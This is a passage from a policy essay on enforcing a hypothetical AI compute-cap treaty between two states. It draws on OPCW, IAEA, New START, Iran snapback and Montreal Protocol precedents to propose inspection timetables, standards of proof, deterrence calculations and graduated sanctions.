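Britain then took the question to the convention's members, where no state has a veto and decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, a special session in June 2018 voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to have the OPCW's staff identify the attackers. Syria's ambassador objected that the decision was political and had no basis in the convention (Al-Sabbagh, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*, 2018). That November, Russia and China tried and failed to obstruct the creation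 of the investigating team (Al-Bab, *Syria chemical attacks*, 2018).

Under the OPCW's June 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, a fact-finding mission determines whether someone used a chemical weapon, and a second team investigates who did it only after the mission has found that use was at least likely. In 2020 the second team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah. Syria ignored a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining weapons, and in 2021 the members suspended its voting rights.

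This was a mild penalty, and the Assad government kept its hidden weapons until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in, and in 2026 they found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The discovery supports the long-held suspicion that Syria's declaration was false, but it came too late to prevent any harm. Syria regained its vote that July (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

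### Iran's unexplained uranium

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report to a director general, who reports to a board of 35 governments. The board decides whether a state has broken its inspection agreement, normally by a simple majority of those voting.

From 2019 the IAEA asked Iran to explain man-made uranium particles at places it had never declared as nuclear sites. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, UN Geneva (2025) reported. The board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases that finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, including by cleaning up locations and giving explanations that were not technically credible. It does not accuse Iran of building a bomb. The board separately found that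 the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. Iran's inspection agreement allows the board to act on that inability alone, so the board did not have to prove diversion.

After the finding, Iran's atomic agency announced a new enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. When the board passed another resolution in November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). In June 2026 the board recorded in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that inspectors had been unable to check Iran's declared material for a year.

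The IAEA's board had put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any Council action (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In late November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites (The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

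The majority vote worked as its designers intended, since neither Iran nor its two powerful supporters could block the finding. But the finding came six years after the questions began, and it did not get the inspectors in.

### Rules worth copying

**An AI agreement should separate fact-finding from assigning blame.** Russia helped to create the Syrian investigation and closed it after it blamed Russia's ally. The OPCW's fact-finding mission, which determined only whether chemicals had been used, kept working throughout. A narrower mandate gives the accused state and its allies less to attack. But the Syrian findings were of limited use until someone named a culprit.

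A compute treaty can mostly avoid that problem. It is clear who must answer for the missing chips, because they were on B's register and B is responsible for everything on its territory. A small expert group could report how many chips were missing, since when, and whether B had let inspectors in. The treaty would state in advance which of those facts amount to a breach.

**The accused state should not be able to stop the fact-finding.** The Syrian investigation ended because it needed a positive vote to continue, much as the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working because filling its seats required consensus. A and B could set up their expert group for the life of the treaty and let it lapse only if both agree. At signing, they could name perhaps 15 experts from several countries, then draw three by lot for each case. If a seat became vacant and the parties could not agree on a replacement,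 an outside official such as the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration could fill it. The group would report by majority, whether or not B took part. This protection matters more here than at the OPCW because a treaty between two states has no other members to outvote the accused.

**An agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a breach.** Baker and colleagues mention two ways to do this. The parties could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the main rule, or they could define the refusal as a separate procedural violation. The procedural version is safer because it doesn't require the parties to infer what the state is hiding. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq partly by inferring that it still had chemical and biological agents it had never accounted for. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed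 its stocks in the early 1990s but could not prove it.

Refusal rules also need an exception for unsafe sites. Iran's ambassador told the board that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Whatever the merits of that claim, A should not be able to damage a site in B and then declare B in breach for keeping inspectors away. The treaty could suspend the duty to open a site while it is unsafe, but still require B to supply records and let inspectors examine chips elsewhere.

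### A timetable for 100,000 missing chips

A should count from the last day inspectors saw the chips in place. With monthly checks, that could be 30 days before they found the shortage. The 230-day estimate also assumes that B uses only the missing chips, but A's monitoring already tolerates up to 129,000 undeclared ones. If B had that many and used all 229,000 chips for one run as soon as the declared ones vanished, the run would finish in 101 days, so A might have only 71 days left after the inspection.

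The following timetable leads to a finding in 30 days. The last two columns give the largest share of a 10^27 run that B could have completed by then.

| Day after inspection | Step | Missing chips alone | With 129,000 undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors report the shortage, and B must stop moving chips | 13% | 30% |
| 5 | B must explain | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | Experts report the facts | 22% | 49% |
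| 30 | Time for a settlement runs out, and A may respond | 26% | 59% |
| 71 | Earliest possible finish | 44% | 100% |

This schedule would not work with quarterly checks. If inspectors had last seen the chips 90 days before, A would have 11 days in the worst case, and B could finish before the experts reported.

Most of the work happens between day 5 and day 20. Baker and colleagues recommend answering ambiguous evidence with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation that applies the normal checks more heavily to the suspicious area. Here, the inspectors would start by enlarging their sample. With 30 of 299 chips missing, the total number missing could be from about 66,000 to 134,000, at 95% confidence. A sample of 3,000 with the same share missing would narrow that range to between 89,000 and 111,000. The inspectors would also look for innocent causes, such as a shipment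 in transit or a company that moved offices without updating the register.

Citing national security would not let B stop any of this. The experts would have no authority to decide whether B's reasons were genuine, so they would avoid the question that divided the WTO's members. B could keep inspectors out of its military base, as the treaty allows, but it would have to account for the chips in some other way. For example, it could bring them to a warehouse outside the gate, where inspectors could check serial numbers and test each chip briefly.

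Suppose B showed the experts 95,000 chips there on day 12. They would report that the chips existed and that nobody had watched them for 42 days, long enough to do 1.7 x 10^26 FLOP, about a sixth of the cap. A would probably accept this once. The treaty could require a running total of such unobserved computing, so that B could not complete a forbidden run by repeating this every few months.

If B produced nothing, the experts would report on day 20 that it had failed to account for about 100,000 chips and had refused access. Under the treaty that would be a breach, and nobody would need to infer what the chips were doing. If the chips were presumed to have spent every day training a single model, that would not establish a breach of the cap until day 201, when their possible total would reach 10^27 FLOP. A could not safely wait that long. The duty to account for chips therefore needs its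 own penalties, heavy enough that B would not accept them in exchange for secrecy.

From day 20 to day 30, a joint commission would give B a private chance to correct the breach. This step would not need B's agreement, because the period would end automatically. If both sides wanted longer, B could switch off some of its declared chips in exchange for an extension. Baker and colleagues list a pause of this kind as an emergency measure and note that it could be expensive. It works best when the suspicion concerns declared data centres, where inspectors can see that the machines are off. If the suspicion concerns missing chips, no one can check that they are off, but B could idle 100,000 other chips as a deposit. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, that would cost about $4.8 million a day, which might make an honest government act faster but would do little to deter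 one determined to build the model.

### How sure A has to be

The OPCW's Syria team uses a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that Syrian prosecutors should not charge any detainee over chemical weapons unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence.

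The International Court of Justice has ruled on how a state can prove a breach when the accused state controls the evidence. In 1946 mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The court held in 1949 that because Albania had exclusive control of the area, Britain could rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The freer use of inference suits a compute treaty well, but A would find it very hard to rule out reasonable doubt.

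Suppose that before the inspection, A thought there was a one in 20 chance that B was cheating. A then learns of the shortage and B's refusal to explain it, and judges this evidence 20 times more likely if B is cheating than if B is honest. The odds of cheating rise from 1:19 to 20:19, or slightly better than even. To be 95% sure, A would need evidence 361 times more likely if B is cheating. A refusal cannot be such strong evidence, because honest governments also have secret bases and dislike explaining them.

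A and B should therefore set different standards of proof for different claims. A count by the expert group is enough to establish the failure to account, since three competent people will seldom disagree about it. Before accusing B of a forbidden run, A should have evidence close to what the court required of Britain, such as an engineer's testimony backed by power records or a copy of the model. The starting guess of one in 20 has no firm basis, and two honest analysts could choose figures that differ by a factor of ten, so severe penalties should not depend on it.

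A model might also be evidence that the run that produced it exceeded the cap. In its 2018 decision, the OPCW reasoned that because Syria had used chemical weapons, it must have left some undeclared. A could argue similarly if B released a model that seemed too capable to have come from a run within the cap. That inference would be much weaker, since better algorithms could explain the model's capability just as well.

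### False alarms

If 1% of an honest B's entries are wrong at any time, a monthly sample of 299 would find an average of three chips missing. If every missing chip led to an inquiry, there would be an inquiry almost every month, and both sides would soon stop taking inquiries seriously.

They could agree to open an inquiry automatically when ten or more of the 299 are missing. An honest B would trigger an inquiry about once in 1,000 inspections, while a real loss of 100,000 chips would almost always trigger one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest automatic triggers of this kind.

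The monthly samples could miss a series of small diversions. If B removed 10,000 chips, 2% of the entries would be wrong, and a monthly sample would turn up fewer than ten missing chips about nine times in ten. Inspectors could detect this by adding the samples up. Over a year, they would check 3,588 chips and find about 72 missing instead of the expected 36, too large a gap to be luck. That is soon enough, since 10,000 chips would need more than six years for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues would also apply part of a penalty to ambiguous violations, or apply a penalty with some probability, so that a state could not gain by committing many of them. Partial penalties seem fair for repeated shortages, but any government would find a penalty imposed by lottery difficult to defend to its public.

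False alarms from intelligence can do more damage, because nobody agreed on the error rate beforehand. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched its containers in Saudi Arabia, with American advisers present, and found no such ingredients. The United States declined to apologise. A treaty could require A to pay for an inquiry that it started on its own intelligence and that found nothing, though a large charge would also discourage honest requests.

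### Using the incident channel

If A and B were the United States and China, they could also use the AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. On day 0 an American official could ask privately whether a Chinese company had moved 100,000 chips and forgotten to report it. Beijing might find that easier to answer than a formal notice. China could also use the channel to report a theft or a warehouse fire before inspectors noticed that chips were missing. A private question in 1993 would have given both governments a way out of the *Yinhe* affair before the accusation became public, though it might not have settled the matter.

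The channel would not help establish that a breach has occurred, because it does not include the verification that Lonergan found missing, and neither government has to answer a question sent through it.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose something closer to a joint commission. Officials would meet regularly, agree on definitions of AI incidents, set reporting procedures, and review each incident afterwards. Technical staff and industry representatives would take part. The model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow.

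That precedent also has a weakness. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In those twenty months, 100,000 chips could finish two forbidden runs and start a third. The treaty's deadlines would therefore have to keep running even if one side refused to talk.

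## Suspending, retaliating and restoring sanctions

By day 30 of the timetable, A has an expert report finding that B cannot account for 100,000 chips, and the treaty lets A respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961 that negotiators paid too little attention to what should come after detection. The debate over a nuclear test ban was then mostly about how to detect explosions. Iklé warned that a government may cheat even if it expects its rivals to find out, as long as it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

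*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the reactions to a treaty violation that Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget. He thought economic sanctions might restrain a cautious government, but the injured state would soon care more about other policies than about a violation it could no longer undo. Military measures could be "restorative", returning the injured state to the position it would have held without the treaty. Iklé doubted that these would deter anyone, since the violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter violations, the injured state had to be ready to go further and make what he called a "double sacrifice", paying for more arms and accepting a more dangerous competition.

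### When a response deters

Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for RAND, put the condition in words: the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The same idea works as arithmetic. Take what B gets by keeping the cap as zero, and let:

- p be the chance that A detects a forbidden run,
- G be B's gain if A never detects it,
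- K be the part of that gain that B keeps if A does detect it,
- L be the cost to B of A's response.

Cheating then brings B a gain of G with probability 1 - p, and K - L with probability p. B does better to comply if

(1 - p)G + p(K - L) < 0

Collecting the terms in p gives G < p(G - K + L), and so

p > G / (G - K + L)

With G set at 100, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Gain kept (K) | Cost of response (L) | p must exceed |
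|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 83% |
| 10 | 60 | 67% |
| 40 | 160 | 45% |
| 60 | 60 | 100% |

Deterrence depends on the difference between L, the loss that the response imposes on a violator, and K, the gain the violator keeps after being caught. Cutting K from 40 to 10 therefore helps exactly as much as raising L from 60 to 90. If K is at least as large as L, the violator is not deterred, however likely detection is. This is Iklé's objection to restorative measures. If A responds to B's forbidden training run only by doing the same, B loses its lead but suffers no further loss, so K and L are both zero.

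The inspections described earlier give some idea of p. A monthly sample of 299 chips would almost certainly reveal that 100,000 were missing from the register, and if p is 95%, L needs to exceed K by only about 5. Hidden sites are harder to detect. If 20 random visits have a 41% chance of finding one, L has to exceed K by 144, which is more than even the harshest response in the table achieves. The formula also assumes that A always responds. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will not respond, then with a 95% chance of detection B expects only a 47.5% chance of a response, and L has to exceed K by about 111.

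K is a particular problem for a compute cap because nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model, whereas inspectors can watch it cut up a missile. If B finishes its run despite the finding, it may keep almost the whole gain, and even certain detection would not deter it unless L exceeded 100. If B stops on day 30, it has done at most 59% of 10^27 FLOP, so its model is no larger than the cap allows and K is close to zero. An early finding is therefore valuable mainly if it persuades B to stop.

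Deterrence also depends on whether B thinks A is complying. If B suspects that A is cheating, keeping the cap looks worse to B by, say, 20. This raises both G and K by 20, because they are gains relative to compliance. K and L are then both 60, and a response that used to deter at 83% no longer deters at all. So A helps deter B by letting B's inspectors see A's own chips.

Nobody can measure G on a scale like this, and governments that cheat probably overrate their ability to hide it. The formula is more useful for comparing treaty designs than for predicting what a government will do.

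### What the law allows without a court

If B breaches the treaty, general international law gives A two options. It can suspend the treaty, so that neither side owes the other what it promised. Or it can take countermeasures, which leave the treaty in force but excuse A for breaking its own obligations to B while the breach lasts.

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets a party to a two-state treaty end it, or suspend all or part of it, if the other party commits a material breach. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts most of it as customary law. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. B would surely argue that a gap in a chip register does neither, so the drafters should state in the treaty that the duty to account for chips is essential to its purpose.

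Under Article 65, A must notify B in writing of what it intends to do and why, and then normally wait three months. If A gave notice on day 30, it would have to wait until about day 120, seven weeks after the earliest date B could have finished. The article makes an exception for "special urgency", but A and B have no court to decide what is urgent. They can avoid the question by setting their own deadlines in the treaty, since Article 60 does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach.

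A dispute over dams on the Danube shows how a state with a real grievance can still break the law by acting too early or going too far. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build the dams together, but Hungary stopped work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. That October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted prematurely, because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted any water and so had not yet broken the treaty. It also ruled that Czechoslovakia could not justify the diversion as a countermeasure, because it was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

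The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the standard account of countermeasures in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, though governments and courts rely on them heavily, and the EU based its enforcement regulation on the same law. Articles 49 to 54 set these limits:

- A may act only against the state that broke its obligation, and only to induce it to comply. As far as possible, A must choose measures that it can later reverse (Article 49).
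- A may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must still respect diplomats and any dispute procedure that binds the two states (Article 50).
- Its measures must be "commensurate with the injury suffered" (Article 51).
- A must first call on B to comply, announce the measures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights (Article 52).
- A must stop as soon as B complies (Article 53).

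Article 54 leaves open how far states that B has not injured may join in.

A also acts at its own risk, because if it is wrong about the breach, its countermeasure is itself a breach. The expert group's count protects A here, because A can show that it did not rely on its own assessment.

The limits on countermeasures make them poorly suited to deterrence. A countermeasure may only be used to induce compliance and must be proportionate to the injury, which makes it close to what Iklé called restorative. It might bring back a government that has drifted out of compliance, but a government weighing whether to cheat will be deterred only if it expects an L well above K. A and B can solve this by agreeing on heavier penalties when they sign the treaty. B would then have consented to the penalties, and A would be applying the treaty instead of relying on an exception to it.

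No such clause would make an attack lawful. Scher and colleagues' list of enforcement tools includes sanctions and visa bans, and ends with disrupting the forbidden project if necessary. Bombing a data centre could not be a countermeasure, so A would have to call it self-defence. The UN Charter allows self-defence in response to an armed attack, and few lawyers would describe a training run as an armed attack.

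### New START, 2023 to 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and required inspections, notifications and twice-yearly data exchanges to verify compliance. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection, and in January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty.

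On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to The Republic, Putin said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to stay under the treaty's caps and did not withdraw, which the treaty permitted on three months' notice. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and said that Russia was still bound. That seems right as far as Putin's stated reason goes, because American support for Ukraine did not breach the treaty.

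The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four responses that closely follow the International Law Commission's rules. In March the United States withheld its twice-yearly data after confirming that Russia would withhold its own. From 1 June it stopped notifying Russia of movements of missiles and launchers, cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors, and withheld telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. It notified Russia of the steps in advance, described them as proportionate and reversible, and kept to the treaty's central limits. It continued to warn Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

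The measures were lawful, but they failed to bring Russia back. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* quotes an American official saying in June 2023 that Moscow had "refused to change" course. The four steps did Russia very little harm, so L in the deterrence condition was close to zero. Russia had not announced an inspection team since February 2020, so the cancelled visas belonged to people who were not travelling, and the United States soon published its own overall totals anyway.

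For nearly three years, the United States and Russia both said they were observing nuclear limits that they could no longer check on site. A US compliance report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. This suggests that Russia roughly complied, but also that Washington could not be sure without inspectors.

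Putin offered in September 2025 to respect New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. The American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, pointed out that the United States had warheads in reserve that it could deploy. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that if their country began adding warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead.

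At Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limiting their arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*). China has little reason to want limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

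A and B should not copy the American response, because a compute cap depends more on inspections than New START did. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect what a data centre computes. If A retaliated by closing its own data centres to B's inspectors, B would have new reason to suspect A, which would raise G and K and weaken deterrence. The treaty should therefore forbid both sides from suspending monitoring in response to a breach.

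### Snapback against Iran

In 2001, Roberts was somewhat more hopeful than Iklé, because the major powers could by then use the UN Security Council to enforce arms control if they cared enough. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran looked for a way to enforce it through the Council even when those powers disagreed. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. Iran's opponents wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to do that.

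Security Council Resolution 2231 solved this by reversing the vote, a mechanism known as **snapback**. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution *continuing* the relief from sanctions. If it did not, the old sanctions came back automatically. A permanent member's veto could therefore bring the sanctions back but not prevent their return.

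The clause is also self-judging, this time on the accuser's side, because a participant only has to believe that the other has failed to keep its commitments, and no one reviews that belief. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use the clause. The other participants and the Council's president replied that a government outside the deal had no right to do so, and Secretary-General António Guterres declined to act. The United States dropped its claim in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) describes both this attempt and the one that succeeded.

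France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before it was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to keep the relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, from China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria (FDD's *UN Security Council Nixes Resolution to Halt Reimposition of Sanctions Against Iran* (2025)), so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months failed a week later, by four votes to nine with two abstentions. UN sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, and the European Union restored its own within days.

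Russia, China and Iran say that the restoration of UN sanctions on Iran has no legal effect. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, examines their arguments. The most substantial concerns the nuclear deal's dispute procedure, which sends a complaint to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers, then to an advisory board and back to the commission. The steps Sedehi lists add up to 50 days. The three European governments had started this process in 2020, but the commission never met on it and the later steps never took place. These governments had also criticised Iran for skipping the same procedure when it began to exceed the deal's limits.

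The three European governments could answer that Resolution 2231 mentions only the notification and the 30 days. Russia and China reply that the deal is an annex to the resolution, so the two texts must be read together. They also argue that governments which had gone along with American sanctions could not claim rights under a deal they had not honoured. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has generally been wary of such "clean hands" arguments. On the Russian and Chinese reading, the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended permanently with it.

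No court can settle this, so each camp has acted on its own reading. The European reading seems stronger, since the resolution has its own trigger and the drafters could have made the other steps a condition of it but did not.

Snapback also revived a committee to supervise the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to investigate violations. The committee decides everything by consensus, including its meeting agendas, so Russia and China can block it without a veto. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, drafted the committee's regular report because members had not agreed on a chair (Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026)). Two members objected to the report. The secretary-general proposed experts for the panel, but the committee never approved them. On 17 September, 11 of the 15 Council members supported a resolution to renew the panel's mandate,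 but Russia and China vetoed it (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026)).

Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. Some governments seem to agree, because a diplomat told the Council that states from several regions had begun notifying the committee of exemptions again. VOA reported that the United States has accused Russia of buying missiles from Iran and supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the restored resolutions. By October Washington was seeking a new monitoring body outside the Council's control, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

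Iran has not complied with the restored resolutions, which require it to suspend enrichment and let inspectors confirm this. Israel and the United States bombed Iran both before and after the sanctions returned, so the effect of snapback cannot be separated from that of the bombing. The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions themselves. Iran signed an agreement on inspections in Cairo on 9 September 2025, 12 days after the Europeans triggered the mechanism, and abandoned it that November.

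Reversing the default worked for the one decision it covered, but it did not extend to appointing a chair, approving a report or renewing a mandate. A and B should make sure that anything restored automatically comes back with its staff, budget and mandate. They should also state who may trigger the restoration and which steps have to come first. The Iranian procedure would have been too slow for them in any case. It takes 80 days, including the Council's 30, and B could finish a forbidden run by day 71.

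### A graduated response to 100,000 missing chips

A and B have no council that can vote, but they can use the same default. The treaty would list measures that start on fixed dates unless B accounts for the chips or both parties agree to wait. The schedule below continues the timetable from the expert report on day 20.

| Starts | Measure | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Weekly checks at B's declared sites, and 40 visits a year to suspect buildings instead of 20 | Three clean monthly samples |
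| Day 30 | B idles 100,000 declared chips, and A withdraws a fifth of the treaty's listed benefits each week | B produces the missing chips and explains what they did |
| Day 71 | A's own cap rises with the computing that B cannot account for | The rise stops when B produces the chips |
| On proof of a forbidden run | A may suspend the cap altogether, but not the inspections | A new agreement |

**More inspections** come first because they burden B little if it is complying. If 26 of 1,000 suspect buildings hide chips, 40 random visits have a 65% chance of finding at least one of those buildings, compared with 41% for 20 visits.

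B would lose all the benefits, such as chip export licences and access to A's cloud services, by day 58, before the worst-case finish. They have to be worth something to B because they make up most of L. If A expects a 95% chance of detection and B keeps a gain of 10 after stopping, benefits worth more than about 15 would be enough. They would not be enough if B continued the run and kept nearly all of the gain. Restoring the benefits on the day B complies gives B a reason to stop at each stage.

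Under the rising cap, A's limit would start to rise on day 71, the earliest date on which B could have finished a forbidden run if it also had 129,000 undeclared chips. From then on, the limit would equal the most computing that B could have done, which grows by about 1% of the original cap each day. By day 120 it would be about 1.5 x 10^27. A could start a permitted run early and extend it as the limit rose, so B could not get ahead.

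B could reasonably object that A would be building a larger model partly because of 129,000 chips that nobody has ever seen. Counting only the missing 100,000 would look fairer, but A's limit would then not rise until day 201. By that time, a cheating B with the hidden stock could have done 2.3 x 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the cap. The harsher count seems preferable because B can stop the rise in A's limit on any day by showing the chips.

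The treaty has to authorise this measure explicitly, because the law on countermeasures favours reversible steps and A cannot untrain a model. Suspension raises a similar difficulty, since the Vienna Convention bars parties from doing anything while a treaty is suspended that would obstruct its resumption.

Neither side should suspend the cap altogether without proof of a forbidden run, because a treaty that either side can end by finding an error in a register will not last. A might also want to leave and use such an error as an excuse. The fixed steps make that harder, because A must go through 51 days of lesser measures, from day 20 to day 71, before it may exceed the cap at all.

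### When the response restarts the race

Retaliating in kind can restart the competition the treaty was meant to stop. If B trained a forbidden model, A trained one to match it, and B then claimed that A's was larger than the schedule allowed, the cap would collapse within months.

The nuclear record is mildly reassuring. Lavrov's pledge after New START expired is itself a threat to answer in kind, and nine months later the three presidents were at least agreeing to talk. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judges that both Washington and Moscow seem poised to deploy more weapons. A race in compute would also start much faster, because a state that already runs a million chips does not need to build anything.

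The threat of suspension works best against the side that would lose an open race. Because the United States leads in AI compute, the end of a cap would probably worry China more, though better algorithms could narrow that gap. A government that expects to win has little to fear from suspension and may even prefer it, so the other side would have to rely on withholding benefits.

A rising cap, like rebalancing in kind, suits a treaty meant to keep either side from gaining a lead, but not one meant to keep dangerous models from existing. Scher and colleagues want the second kind of treaty, and their enforcement tools do not include a matching run. States that share their aim should drop the rising cap from the schedule and increase the benefits.

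Iklé would probably have found that too timid, because he argued that the injured state must visibly accept the risk of renewed competition. His argument is strong when two states care only about relative strength. A can still keep the threat while limiting its use, because A may exceed the cap but doesn't have to. On day 71 A could announce how far its limit had risen, prepare the run, and leave the chips idle for a few weeks while B decided whether to open the warehouse.

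## Pressure from chip suppliers, markets and third states

Losing chip licences and cloud access hurts B only if B cannot buy the same things from someone else, so A needs other suppliers to hold back too. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) call this way of enforcing law "outcasting". Members deny a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation, which takes no police or soldiers. WTO retaliation works this way, since the government that wins a dispute raises the tariffs itself.

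Outcasting doesn't require a court either, but the legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro found that most modern regimes have some body rule on the breach first. Excluding a member usually means withholding something the treaty promised it. If every member could do that on suspicion alone, others would retaliate and the regime would break down. One exception is CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Customs officers stop any listed animal or plant that lacks the right permit, without a tribunal's ruling. This is safe because the standard is public and technical, and the sanction affects only that shipment.

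Chips suit this model because, if inspectors register new chips at the factory, customs officers in every member state could turn back any chip whose serial number is not in the register. Cutting off a whole country is a bigger step and needs either a finding like the expert group's or a rule that depends on a public fact.

### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It based trade restrictions on membership, which was public. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they later barred non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept the limits anyway.

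Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the chemicals the protocol first covered has almost ended. The trade ban probably helped. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, joined in 1992. But a fund set up in 1990 also paid poorer countries to convert their factories, and chemical companies soon had substitutes to sell, so the effect of the ban alone is unknown.

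Members of the Montreal Protocol have been far more reluctant to cut off trade with one another than with non-members. They can suspend a violator's trading rights, but only by a collective decision, which is why Hathaway and Shapiro class the protocol as an adjudicated regime. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production, the other members restricted its exports. Russia closed its CFC factories in 2000, after foreign donors had paid for the closures. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected and prosecuted foam makers, and emissions fell. The other members did not suspend any of China's trading rights.

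A compute treaty could use the same rule to attract members. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment chiefly to states outside the treaty, while states that join may keep using AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they expect that, if the United States and China halted development, the next-closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. Their rule would be harder to enforce than the CFC ban, because a forbidden training run can't be detected in the atmosphere and governments that gave up compute would have no substitute for it.

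### Lists that work through banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no treaty and no tribunal, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Assessors from other countries visit each one, read its laws, and check whether its police and regulators apply them.

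The Financial Action Task Force can put a government with serious gaps on one of two public lists. According to the Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss anti-corruption organisation, the grey list is for countries that are working with the task force to fix their weaknesses. The black list is for high-risk countries, and the task force calls for extra checks or countermeasures against them. Banks that handle payments from a listed country then tend to ask more questions, charge more or close accounts.

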